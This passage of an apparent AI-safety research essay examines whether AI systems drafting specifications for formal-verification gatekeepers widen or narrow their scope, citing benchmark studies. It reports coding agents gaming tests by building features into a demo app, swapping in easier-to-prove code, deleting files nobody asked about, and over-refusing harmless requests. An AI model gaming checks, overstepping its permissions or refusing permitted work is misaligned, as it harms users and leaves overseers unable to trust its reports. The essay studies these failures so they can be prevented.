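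#### How likely the conditions are to hold together

The four conditions tend to hold together, so even if each had an even chance, all four would hold more often than the one time in 16 expected if they were independent. If a company has a fleet of capable agents maintain a gatekeeper for years, lets them run the verifier, and rewards them for the network's performance, then preferences, foresight and lasting influence all become likely. If busy reviewers read only part of the text, the agents also have room to act on their preferences. A model that writes a single draft and never learns what happened to it probably fails at least two of the conditions. The case for intrinsic growth is therefore much stronger for the kind of drafting that Ammann now expects than for the supervised copilots of 2024.

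### When training rewards wide coverage

A drafter could also widen the scope out of habit, without preferring any outcome after deployment. Suppose developers train it on records of past accidents and reward it for each accident that its specification would have prevented. Let b be the reward for preventing one, p the chance that a new clause does so, and c the penalty for adding a clause. Adding the clause pays, on average, if:

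p × b > c

With b at 1 and c at 0.01, any clause with more than a 1% chance of preventing an accident is worth adding. With no penalty, every clause with any chance of preventing one is worth adding. Training would then favour drafters that write long specifications, whether or not they represent the purpose of a specification.

This route is also an inference, and training could have the opposite effect. Developers who rewarded short specifications, or ones that the prover could handle quickly, would get drafters that leave too much out. When developers learn from incidents, there is some reason to expect drafters to cover too much instead, because accidents are recorded but the good that a wrongly blocked plan would have done is not. A trainer can correct for this by including good plans in the training data and penalising the drafter when its specification blocks them. In the battery example,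 the drafter would then have to weigh the benefit of the heating limit against the loss of plan B.

### Why the demand for relevant effects may not run out

Rule-driven growth depends even less on the drafter, because it comes from the requirement to model every relevant effect. Each outcome in the specification has causes, and modelling those causes can reveal further outcomes that seem to matter.

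Cold weather increases the demand for electricity, so the battery company's drafter adds electric heaters to the model. In the new model, some plans leave homes without heat, and someone proposes counting cold homes as a harm. Homes can also be cold because of poor insulation or interruptions to the gas supply, so the drafter adds those. The gas supply then turns out to depend on electric pumps.

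Whether this ever stops depends on how many new items each item brings. Call the average r. If r is below 1, a model that starts with N items ends up with about:

N / (1 − r)

Ten items become 20 if r is 0.5, and 100 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the process continues until somebody stops it. This is simplified, because real causes overlap and the same item will often come up twice. But it shows that the demand for coverage doesn't always lead to unlimited growth, and that small changes in what counts as relevant can greatly change the total.

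Over-approximation lowers r. If the drafter assumes that heaters may use any amount of power up to the capacity of their connections, it doesn't need to model insulation or weather. It can also leave out detail that is irrelevant to the specification, but more detail becomes relevant if the specification grows.

Omohundro's comments show how readily a careful person follows the chain. In a discussion of self-driving cars, he listed ten ways criminals might misuse control of them, including murder for hire, theft of catalytic converters, insurance fraud and causing several crashes at once to overwhelm the emergency response. He stressed that there were many more, and wanted formal models of every level, from the software to the law. Discussing a ship that had lost power, he asked about its generators, its anchor, the port's tugboats and the maintenance records. He hopes that provable rules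 will one day cover every physical system, from its materials to its upkeep.

Each of these suggestions is sensible by itself, and a person made all of them. Omohundro was describing what safety requires, not asking for a gatekeeper to expand. A specification based on these comments would still cover most of the economy.

Two points in the position paper add to the pressure for expansion. AI systems change the situations they work in, so the gatekeeper's own approvals can make a model incomplete. Human drivers, for example, may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. Also, a proof that relies on the laws of physics holds only where those laws are known to be accurate, so Dalrymple and colleagues would have the specification require the system to stay within that range. The gatekeeper then has to check whether the system does so, which matters mainly because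 the model would otherwise be unreliable.

### Whether "agent-driven" is the right name

Neither of these weaker routes requires a drafter that prefers some outcome in the world, so neither is agent-driven in Bengio's sense of goal-directedness. The theorems about power-seeking show how misleading such names can be. Turner and Tadepalli's result applies even to a Pac-Man that picks one of three outcomes at random, and it survives two times in three because two of those outcomes involve surviving.

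Random drafting would produce wide specifications for the same reason. If a drafter can include or leave out each of ten outcomes, there are 1,024 possible lists. Only 11 of them contain fewer than two outcomes, so a drafter that chose a list at random would include at least two about 99% of the time. No real drafter chooses this way, and Thorstad's objection to counting applies here too, but the example shows that a drafter can tend strongly towards wide scope without having any aim.

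Bostrom has a related complaint about Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

One way to tell the cases apart is to block the drafter's usual path and see whether it looks for another. Suppose the battery company forbids its drafter from adding outcomes to the specification. A drafter that had the goal of making the gatekeeper protect household budgets could try something else, such as raising the default level of utility so that higher bills count as harm. A drafter with a trained habit of adding clauses would probably stop adding them. The habit still counts as intrinsic growth, because it is a learned tendency of an AI system inside the gatekeeper, but "training-driven" would describe it better.

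To test whether the demand that the model cover every relevant effect is what makes the scope grow, imagine replacing the AI drafter with a team of diligent engineers. If the scope would keep growing, the rule is responsible. But the engineers would get tired or run out of money, and each extra variable would take them days, while an AI drafter can add a thousand overnight. So even a drafter with no goal of widening the scope removes the main limit on it, which was the work of writing everything down.

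## Whether AI-written specifications and models cover too much or too little

If AI drafters tend to widen a gatekeeper's scope, their specifications should already show it. Most measurements come from software, where researchers can test a specification against results known to be right or wrong. Several studies from 2026 let readers compare specifications that demand too much of a program with those that demand too little.

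### Preconditions, postconditions and four errors

A specification for a program usually has two parts. The precondition states when a promise applies, and the postcondition states what the promise is. For the battery controller, the promise might be that the current stays below the line's rating (the postcondition) whenever the sensors are working (the precondition). If P is the precondition, Q the postcondition and C(x) the program's result for input x, the verifier has to show:

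for every input x: if P(x) is true, then Q(x, C(x)) is true

Each part can be too strong or too weak, which makes four possible errors.

| Error | Example for the battery | What the controller must do |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strong | The promise applies only in mild weather | Keep the same promise in fewer situations |
| Precondition too weak | The promise applies even when the sensors have failed | Keep the same promise in more situations |
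| Postcondition too strong | The current must stay below half the rating | Keep a bigger promise in the same situations |
| Postcondition too weak | Only the average current must stay below the rating | Keep a smaller promise in the same situations |

A specification therefore covers more if its drafter omits a condition from the precondition, and less if the drafter omits one from the postcondition.

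A postcondition can be too strong without widening the gatekeeper's scope. Halving the permitted current only makes the gatekeeper stricter, whereas adding a requirement about household heating widens its scope. A test that counts wrongly rejected results can't distinguish the two, so someone has to read the postcondition.

### Specifications that promise too little

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changeCase, a short Java method that swaps capital and small letters and returns any other character unchanged. An AI-written specification for it had errors in both the precondition and the postcondition. The precondition admitted only characters from "A" to "z" in the computer's ordering, which excludes "+" and "~", although the method handles them correctly. The postcondition required only that a small letter become some capital letter, so a method that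 turned every small letter into Q would have satisfied it. It allowed any result for a capital letter. The verifier accepted the specification because the method does meet these weak requirements.

An existing measure, the completeness rate, detects part of the problem. It is the share of program versions with small, deliberately added faults that fail verification. With 33 faulty versions of changeCase, the AI-written specification scored 0.36 and an exact one scored 0.94. An empty specification, which guarantees nothing, still scored 0.09, because verification can fail for reasons unrelated to the guarantee. Removing the bad precondition from the AI-written specification fixed one of its two errors but raised its score only to 0.39. The score alone doesn't show a drafter which part to change, or in which direction.

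Misu and colleagues built Spec-Harness to score the four errors separately. To test the postcondition, it takes an input with its correct result and checks whether the specification accepts the pair. It then alters the result and checks whether the specification rejects the new pair. They applied it to nearly 15,000 specifications that a verifier had accepted. Six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote about 95% of these, and two older tools produced the rest.

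About 23% of the specifications had no postcondition. Only 36% both accepted at least three-quarters of the correct results and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. 19% accepted every correct result but rejected fewer than a quarter of the wrong ones.

These figures suggest that AI-written specifications usually demand too little, but much of the effect comes from the choice of sample. The sample included only specifications that had passed verification against a correct program. A postcondition that rejected the program's correct results would normally have failed, as would a precondition that allowed inputs on which the program crashes. Most specifications that demanded too much were therefore excluded before scoring. There may have been many of them, because even the best combination of model and prompt got only 68% of the methods in one benchmark through the verifier, and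 38% in the other.

The example in a prompt can also determine how much a specification covers. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with its own verifier. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately written definition of the right result. The figure was 2.7% and 2.3% on two other benchmarks.

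Vempaty and colleagues think the prompt is a plausible cause, since its worked example has no postcondition either. They tested only one model and didn't try other prompts, so they can't be sure. If they are right, a company could accidentally set a gatekeeper's scope through the sample specification it gives its drafter to follow. Drafts would have no heating clause if the sample lacked one, and including one in the sample might put heating into every draft.

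Their own system requires each postcondition to refer to a separate definition. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 14.8% failed them on another. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could errors in translation or in the tests. On the second benchmark, 1,316 programs were verified and gave the right answers, but only 535 of them passed further checks, which included tests of the specification itself. So an AI system can often write a correct program and prove something about it without correctly specifying what the program should do.

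### Errors in both directions

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on whether AI-written specifications cover too much or too little, in *Verus-SpecGym*, because they tested for all four errors and kept the specifications that demanded too much. They gave AI agents 581 problems in ordinary language from the contest website Codeforces and asked them to write a precondition and a postcondition for each, but not the program. The agents had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem.

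Many of the tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break each other's programs. When a hack succeeds, the program gives a wrong answer that looked right to its author, and a good postcondition should reject that answer. When the website rejects a hack because the input breaks the problem's rules, a good precondition should reject that input too. Problems had more than 200 tests on average, and a specification had to pass all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models succeeded on between 21.5% and 25.5%.

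The next table shows the average share of tests that each of the three stronger models failed.

| Model | Precondition too strong | Precondition too weak | Postcondition too strong | Postcondition too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.4% | 9.1% | 10.8% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 9.0% | 17.4% | 12.2% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.5% | 32.9% | 34.2% | 34.5% |

A specification that doesn't compile fails in every column, so the differences between the columns are more informative than the totals. For all six models, including the open-weight ones, both parts of the specification failed more tests by being too weak than by being too strong. The difference is only a tenth of a percentage point for Gemini's postconditions, but it is large for GPT-5.3-Codex.

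The models therefore left out conditions fairly consistently. These omissions make preconditions cover too many situations and postconditions guarantee too little.

The experiment's design probably explains some of this. The agents could try their drafts on three sample cases, all of which a correct specification had to accept. They had no samples that it should reject, so they could discover that a draft was too strong, but not that it was too weak. Also, most of the cases that a specification should reject come from hacks, which are harder than ordinary contest tests.

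The individual errors were often small. One problem required pairs of numbers with no common factor. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification ruled out only pairs in which both numbers were even, so it accepted 3 and 6. On another problem, Gemini wrote a complicated postcondition that rejected correct answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded with a simpler one.

Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification and found that it could solve 153 of them in Python, so the errors didn't usually come from failing to understand the problem. Similarly, an AI system that could run an electricity network well might still write a poor description of what good operation is.

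GPT-5.3-Codex attempted the whole benchmark three times. It succeeded on 35% of the problems in all three attempts and failed on 24% in all three. If the attempts had been independent, those figures would have been about 18% and 8%. So some of its errors persist, perhaps because some problems are harder, but many appear in one attempt and not in the next. Scope growth depends mainly on the persistent errors, since a drafter would repeat them at each revision.

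### Copying what already exists

An AI drafting a specification often sees more than the request. A company may also show it the system already in use, which may be faulty. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this situation with 1,403 C programs that contestants had written for 500 contest problems. Of these programs, 903 gave wrong answers. The researchers gave three models the problem and a program, without mentioning that the program might be faulty, and asked for a specification.

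A faulty program should fail verification against a specification that follows the stated problem. When a faulty program passed, Wang and colleagues used test cases to find out whether the specification was "misled", meaning it had copied the fault, or was too weak to catch it.

| Model | Faulty programs that passed | Specification copied the fault | Specification too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 | 48 | 35 |
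| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69 | 36 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 27 | 6 |

GPT-5.5 let the fewest faulty programs through, but four-fifths of those had a specification that copied the fault. The automatic sorting of these programs agreed only moderately with human judgement, so the exact fraction is uncertain.

Few faulty programs passed, but only about a quarter of all the faulty programs received a specification that the researchers classed as faithful to the problem. Many of the other specifications didn't compile or made the program fail for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 also wrote over 300 specifications that the researchers couldn't classify, often because they were too complicated for the tests.

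Even the quarter of specifications judged faithful may include some that demand too much. When a specification made a faulty program fail, the researchers checked whether the specification accepted wrong results, but their rules didn't require it to accept right ones. A specification that rejected every possible result would therefore count as faithful. The study is good evidence about copying and weakness, but it provides almost none about specifications that demand too much.

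For the battery company, copying would make the new gatekeeper's checks depend partly on the current controller. If the controller doesn't use the temperature of the line, the drafter may treat temperature as irrelevant. This would keep the scope of a first draft close to what the company already has. But in later revisions the drafter would also see the previous specification, so copying would preserve any clause already in it, even one the company never wanted.

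A team that keeps whichever draft specifications verify will tend to keep ones that copy the code. For the 500 correct programs, 22.7% of the models' specifications passed the verifier when the models saw only the code, compared with 18.5% when they also saw the problem. In one problem, the task is to count the cells in a diamond that grows outward step by step. When GPT-5.5 saw the problem, it defined each diamond in terms of the previous one, as the problem does, and the verifier couldn't prove that the program's formula matched this definition. When it saw only the code, it copied the formula, and the proof succeeded immediately.

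### Failed proofs conceal the direction of an error

A program can fail verification because the specification is too strict or because the prover is too weak. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart. Six models wrote specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems in the language of Rocq, a proof checker. For each problem, an AI prover then had to prove that the specification accepts every result in a set of correct ones, about 756 on average. The specification failed if the prover could also show that it accepts any of ten wrong results.

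Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest score, 28%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 the lowest, 1%. But specifications that human experts had written and reviewed scored only 30% with the same prover, so the scores reflect the difficulty of the proofs as much as the quality of the specifications. Many drafts never reached the prover because they did not compile, and even Gemini's compiled only 78% of the time.

Across the six models, 107 specifications accepted all the correct results, and the prover couldn't show that any of them accepted a wrong one. That seems to contradict the other studies, which found that specifications were often weak. One reason may be that the problems were simple and the tests numerous, so a specification that passed them all was unlikely to be loose. Another is that the study counts a wrong result as rejected whenever the prover fails to prove that the specification accepts it,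 so a loose specification could pass because the prover was too weak to expose it.

Overly strict specifications are even harder to detect this way. If a specification rejects a correct result, the prover fails, but it also fails when a proof exists and is too difficult to find. Yang and colleagues found one clear case by reading the specification. The task was to return the longest string in a list, or the first one if several tie for longest. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a specification that compiled, but its conditions contradicted each other for a list containing "a" twice, so no answer could satisfy them. A gatekeeper using a specification with this kind of flaw would block every plan in any situation that triggered the contradiction.

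### Preconditions as small world models

These studies tested descriptions of programs, not of power grids. But like a world model, a precondition determines which situations the verifier considers. A precondition that is too weak works like a sound over-approximation, while one that is too strong leaves out situations that do occur, which is the more dangerous error in a world model.

A Codeforces problem about rectangles shows the drawback of the safer error, which is to cover too many inputs. The problem guarantees that some point lies in all the rectangles except at most one, and asks for such a point. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex both left the guarantee out of their preconditions. The verifier would then have to consider sets of rectangles for which no such point exists, so nobody could verify even a correct program.

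Houdini, one of the two older tools in the study by Misu and colleagues, shows the opposite extreme. It generates many candidate conditions from templates, rather than using a language model, and deletes those that the verifier can disprove. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. In 91% of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, so the program passed because there was no case left to check. Houdini still had the best verification rate of all the methods, at 94% on one of the benchmarks.

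A gatekeeper could fail in the same way. Its check requires a plan to meet the limit under every model in M, the class of accepted world models. A drafter might add assumptions that look like extra caution but contradict each other. No model would then satisfy them all, so M would be empty and every plan would pass. This is the extreme case of the rule that removing a model from M can never shrink the set of permitted plans.

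The other older tool, Daikon, infers conditions from recordings of a program as it runs. For a program that computes absolute values, it typically inferred that if the input is one of three recorded numbers, the output is one of three recorded numbers. This is true but doesn't cover any other input. A drafter that fits a model of demand to meter readings from one mild winter risks the same mistake, unless it also uses what engineers know about cold winters.

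Writing a world model also requires choosing a level of abstraction, meaning what to include and what to ignore. Specula, a system in which AI agents write formal models of existing software, has shown that agents lack a reliable basis for this choice. They fall back on textbook invariants, standard conditions that should always hold, such as two processes never holding the same lock.

For an electricity network, the textbook conditions would concern quantities such as voltage, frequency and current. A drafter that relied on them might include a frequency limit that the company doesn't need and overlook the homes that depend on the battery on cold evenings. This habit would make the scope more conventional, which could widen it in some respects and narrow it in others. Every copy of a model would share the habit, because all the copies have learned from the same textbooks.

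### Is there a lean towards covering too much?

None of these studies found a general tendency to write demanding specifications. Models most consistently leave conditions out, and the most common serious failure is a postcondition that guarantees little or nothing. This counts against current models having a strong general tendency to demand too much, but it is much weaker evidence about scope growth, because most of the benchmarks couldn't have detected a tendency in that direction.

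Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, wrote a specification by hand that got full marks on two tests, even though its precondition accepted none of the inputs that the program was supposed to handle. It scored well because its postcondition accepted every right result and rejected every wrong one. They then tried four ways of having GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications for 350 existing tasks, but those runs couldn't show how often real drafts have this fault, because in many cases the testing software failed. Of the 469 specifications that didn't pass the tests of behaviour, 76% had run into such an error.

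What counts as "too much" can also be unclear. One of their tasks is calculating the area of a triangle. The reference specification, which is supposed to define the right answer, has a misplaced condition, so it accepts an area of 999 for a triangle with a base of 2 and a height of 3. The AI-written specification requires the correct area, 3. A benchmark that treated the reference as correct would count the AI-written one as too strict, although it requires exactly what the task asks for. Similarly, if a drafter proposes a limit on cold homes, comparing its draft with an earlier specification won't show whether the company left heating out by mistake or on purpose.

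The benchmarks also leave little room for scope to grow. Agarwal and colleagues fixed the format of the inputs and outputs before the agents started. An agent could demand more of the output, but it couldn't bring in a new part of the world, because a problem about pairs of numbers has nothing like household heating to add. Almost every excessive demand in these benchmarks therefore makes the specification stricter rather than widening its scope. The drafters also wrote each specification from scratch, whereas scope would grow over a series of revisions.

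Feedback can lead coding agents to write stronger postconditions, but these are harder to prove. Misu and colleagues gave three agents their Spec-Harness scores while they worked, and asked them to submit a draft once its postcondition accepted enough right results and rejected enough wrong ones. On one benchmark, the share of specifications that met this standard on unseen tests rose from 60% to 75% for Codex and from 52% to 62% for Claude Code. However, the share that Claude Code could get through the verifier fell from 86% to 74%. Across both benchmarks, Claude Code submitted 37 specifications that reached the target but failed verification.

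So the omissions in these studies may reflect the feedback the models received more than any fixed tendency. Verification on its own favours weak specifications. A company that judged its drafter by how many past accidents a specification would have prevented might get the opposite result from the same model. Whether a drafter would also change a definition just to improve its score is a separate question.

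A drafter that adds unnecessary clauses as often as it drops necessary ones could still make a specification grow if people correct the omissions more often. Suppose that over several years it adds 20 unnecessary clauses and drops 20 that the company needs. Accidents and near misses lead the company to restore 15 of the dropped clauses, but it notices and removes only five of the unnecessary ones, so the specification ends up ten clauses longer. If blocked plans cost the company a lot of money, it might instead remove more clauses than it restores, and the specification would shrink.

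### From programs to physical systems

The percentages will not carry over to safety in the physical world. Contest problems are short and self-contained, and Wang and colleagues point out that the requirements in these problems are more detailed and less ambiguous than those in industry. A request to stop a battery overloading a network leaves much more unspecified, so a drafter would probably omit more of what the company wants and also have more room to add things. However, newer models have already replaced many of those studied, and error rates on short problems will probably keep falling.

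Physical specifications also involve choices that the benchmarks leave out. A grid specification, for example, needs a probability limit and a time span. There is also no official list of acceptable outcomes for a grid, whereas contest results are either right or wrong and someone has usually prepared a list of both.

Other findings don't depend on the field. A specification that guarantees nothing will pass verification in any field, and so will one whose assumptions rule out every situation. Copying is also likely in other fields, because an AI drafting a specification for a power grid will usually see the existing controller, earlier specifications and a template. These are reasons to expect under-coverage in physical settings too, though nobody can yet say how often it will occur.

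To test for scope growth directly, researchers could give the drafter a request whose boundaries the company has already settled, along with data on many more variables than the request needs. The drafter would then revise the specification 20 times, receiving routine news about the network between revisions, while the researchers counted the outcomes and variables it added and removed. A team of human engineers would do the same job with the same news, to help separate growth caused by the drafter's training from growth caused by the design's own rules.

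## Whether drafters shape the check to suit their own score

A drafter that leaves a requirement out of a specification may have overlooked it. But if its score depends on something passing the check, training could also teach it to leave requirements out to raise its score. A score based on prevented accidents could instead teach it to add requirements. In both cases, the drafter would behave as if it had a stake in what the gatekeeper checks, even without the lasting goals that arguments about influence-seeking assume.

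Nobody seems to have tested whether AI drafters shape a gatekeeper's specification to suit their own score. The closest evidence comes from coding agents, AI systems that write, run and repair software over many steps. These agents sometimes do the least that a check requires and sometimes do much more than anyone asked.

### Choosing something easier to prove

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications. Human curators had approved the specifications, and the agents couldn't change them. In one version of the task, the agents had to prove that existing code met the specifications. In the other, they also had to write the code.

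One of the projects finds the cheapest way to assign workers to jobs. Its original 409-line code uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast but hard to reason about. Three of the agents instead wrote 164-line programs that try every possible assignment and keep the cheapest. With 20 workers there are more than two quintillion assignments, so these programs would be too slow for real work. But they are much easier to prove correct, because a program that tries every assignment can't miss the best one. Each of the three agents proved all 19 specifications about its own code, but only 12 about the original.

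Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one. In those cases, the agents proved all 250 specifications when they could choose the code, and 201 when they couldn't. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show the average effect. Across all 172 pairings of an agent with a project, 13 ended in a complete set of proofs only when the agent wrote the code, and 17 only when it didn't. Writing code takes time and introduces errors, and only the strongest agent completed more projects when it wrote the code.

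The agents broke no rule by doing this. The task was to write code that meets the specifications, and the simpler programs give the right answers, though slowly. The specifications set no limit on running time. A customer would presumably want a program fast enough to use, but that wish, like the battery company's concern about cold homes, was not in the text.

A drafter has a similar freedom when it writes a world model, because several models can fit the same data and some make proofs much easier. The battery company's drafter could shorten its proofs by leaving out the temperature of the line. It could do this safely by assuming the worst case, or dangerously by ignoring heat, which would let plan D through. Both options narrow the gatekeeper's scope, but a drafter rewarded for the number of plans it can prove safe would score better by ignoring heat.

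The agents' other behaviour in Vero doesn't look like a deliberate search for easy targets. They usually settled on their code early and spent the rest of the 90 minutes on proofs, even when the code was causing the difficulty. In one project, Claude Opus 4.8 tried in 16 files to prove that a function it had written was equivalent to the curators' version, when it could have rewritten the function to match.

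### Satisfying the check and missing the purpose

In Vero, the agents chose only the code. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which agents also wrote the specifications. Under Philipp's supervision, they produced most of a roughly 78,000-line collection of security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with its own verifier. The verifier proved 49,280 facts about the code, but for most modules these facts concerned only crashes and similar run-time errors, not whether the software worked as intended.

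Some code had serious defects even though its proofs succeeded. An agent's code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, packed two bits of a message into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of the scheme. Standard test values for the larger versions exposed the mistake. In SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, an agent put two inputs in the wrong order when deriving the encryption keys. No specification required the right order, so every proof succeeded. The opening exchange with an independent program also succeeded, but the first encrypted message failed.

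Philipp also found that an agent facing a weak check may get around it and report success, though the two defects look more like ordinary oversights. The project had no comparison in which somebody else wrote the specifications, so it can't show whether agents write weaker specifications for code they have to verify themselves. Philipp concludes that people can trust an agent to establish only what it gets strong feedback on. By that reasoning, people couldn't trust a drafter to establish coverage, because the verifier gives no feedback on it.

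Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, ran a more controlled experiment. They asked two coding agents, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a library of parts that other programmers could reuse. They scored the results with 222 tests, which operated a demonstration app built on the library.

In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They delivered real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, but couldn't read them. One of these agents never ran them, and it delivered a real library that passed 161 tests. The other 11 runs all scored 221 or 222.

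But in seven of those 11 runs, the agent had built at least one major feature directly into the demonstration app, and the library's version was missing or unused. One agent delivered no library. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one of the seven runs, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed after the library's resizing code was switched off. The same change to a properly connected library made 12 of those tests fail.

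When the prompt described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal", all three Claude runs used their libraries properly, compared with one of three under looser instructions. GPT-5.5 bypassed its library under both prompts whenever it ran the tests. With three runs per combination, these differences are only suggestive.

The tests were accurate, since a correct library would have passed every one. The agents neglected the part of the request that the tests didn't measure. A drafter could do the same with a score that seems to reward wide coverage. Suppose its developers score a specification by how many of 50 known accidents it would have prevented. The drafter could write 50 narrow clauses, each describing one accident, and get a perfect score for a specification that covers almost nothing else. Testing the specification on accidents the drafter hasn't seen would make this much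 harder.

### Doing more than anyone asked

Coding agents also take actions that nobody requested. Qu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) with 500 harmless tasks and about 7,500 runs. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains obvious rubbish and an old file with the only copy of a live database's password. Several agents deleted that file.

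Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never overstepped in a set of scenarios whose prompts spelled out what it was allowed to touch. When Qu and colleagues removed only that passage from the prompts, it overstepped in 17.1% of the scenarios. The software around the model had a larger effect than these stated limits. Three products that let agents proceed freely had overstepping rates between 5.4% and 27.7%, while one that asks before continuing stayed between 0.2% and 4.5%. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product.

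This suggests that the battery company could prevent many additions by listing what the gatekeeper should leave alone. But Qu and colleagues warn that an agent with an explicit list may only be matching its actions to the text, without working out what the user's limits are. An addition the company hadn't thought to exclude could still get through.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, studied what AI agents do when users only ask questions. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had an AI system take over as the user and ask questions, such as why a piece of code was slow. According to an AI judge, Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of the sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In a small human check weighted to represent all the sessions, the person agreed with only 55% of the judge's positive verdicts,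 because some of the edits changed only comments or documents. Across all the study's scenarios, overreach was mild, averaging about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10.

These experiments measured actions, whereas a drafter that adds a clause only proposes it. An agent that treats a question about slow code as a request to rewrite it might well treat a question about cold homes as a request for a heating limit, but no one has measured that.

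#### Refusing too much after safety training

Safety training provides evidence about unrequested restrictions. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that look similar, a problem that *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) links to stronger optimisation for safety. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 leading models in which safety scores and unnecessary refusals had a rank correlation of 0.89. Models with higher safety scores therefore tended to refuse more harmless requests, although a correlation between models can't show that the training caused this.

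Newer models do better on the older tests. The models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) refused at most 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an early collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. They refused between 15% and 45% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer and harder collection.

The same paper separates refusals by the model from blocks by the safety filter in front of it. On one difficult set of harmless prompts, the filter for Anthropic's Opus 5 blocked 17.4%, and the model refused another 6.2%. The filter, the nearest thing here to a gatekeeper, caused almost three-quarters of the unnecessary refusals. This kind of filter only classifies text, so it can block too much without preferring any outcome in the world.

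A model or filter that refuses unnecessarily is usually still screening for harmful requests, but too strictly. Such refusals show that training against harm can make a system too cautious, but they are weaker evidence that a drafter would add new kinds of outcome to a specification.

### Three ways to score a drafter

How developers score a drafter probably has a large effect on which of these tendencies it learns. The table compares three arrangements and separates what researchers have measured in software from what is only inferred about gatekeepers.

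| How the drafter earns its score | Direction it favours | Measured in software | Inferred for gatekeepers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own code or plans pass the check | Narrower scope | Agents that write both the specification and the code often leave out required behaviour | Having to pass the check makes the omissions worse |
| Its specification catches harms | Wider scope | Rewarding a model for rejecting wrong results makes its specifications more demanding | The drafter would add new outcomes as well as stricter limits |
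| Its specification agrees with one that people wrote | Scope close to the human version | A reward for matching a human reference gives a model little reason to go beyond it | The drafter would also copy the reference's gaps |

#### When the drafter has to pass its own check

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, had Claude Opus 4.8 repair 500 real software faults. Working normally, it repaired 85%. Writing its own formal specification first made almost no difference, but when the researchers supplied a correct specification, it repaired about 95%. They also had AI auditors examine specifications the model had written. The auditors accepted 56%, and found that 42.5% covered too few of the functions involved in the repair and 13.1% demanded something that correct code would not satisfy.

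Covering too few functions is much closer to narrowing the scope than setting a loose limit is. But the model may have left functions out for reasons other than having to pass the check. Models also omitted conditions in the contest problems that Agarwal and colleagues used, where they wrote specifications for programs they never had to write. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having one model write specifications for its own code and for another system's, then comparing what it leaves out.

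Until someone does this, it seems wise to keep drafting the specification separate from planning. If one AI system both drafted the battery's specification and planned its charging, leaving household heating out of the specification would get plan B approved. The strand that ARIA cancelled in 2025 would have separated the two jobs. A fleet of general-purpose agents makes it easier for one model to do both.

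A system that has to pass the check can help improve it. While developing Vero, Ye and colleagues let agents submit a formal proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or untrue of the original code. They confirmed 38 faulty specifications this way, including one of a pair that together required a function to both accept and reject the character "=". People judged every case, so the agents could challenge a requirement but not remove it. Agents can't use this method to report that a requirement is missing.

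#### When the score counts harms caught

In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to write specifications for existing programs. They rewarded a model if the program passed verification against the specification the model wrote, and gave it more for each wrong result the specification rejected. They also trained one model with each reward alone to find out what each contributed.

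| Main reward in training | Wrong results rejected | Programs verified |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 17.8% | 1.7% |
| Verification only | 19.1% | Below 4.4% |
| Verification and rejection | 22.2% | 4.4% |
| Rejection only | 29.4% | Below 1.7% |

The model rewarded only for rejection most closely resembles a drafter scored only on harms caught. Its specifications rejected the most wrong results, but fewer programs passed verification than before training. Some of the specifications probably required things the programs don't do, though others may just have been too hard to prove.

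Requiring verification limited what the specifications demanded because Huang and colleagues treated the existing programs as correct, so any specification that one of them violated had to be wrong. The battery company has no controller that it already knows to be safe, so it would have to rely on penalising the drafter for blocking good plans. For each kind of clause the drafter might add, those plans would have to include some that the clause could block. If every plan kept homes warm, a heating limit would block none of them, and the drafter would not be penalised for adding it.

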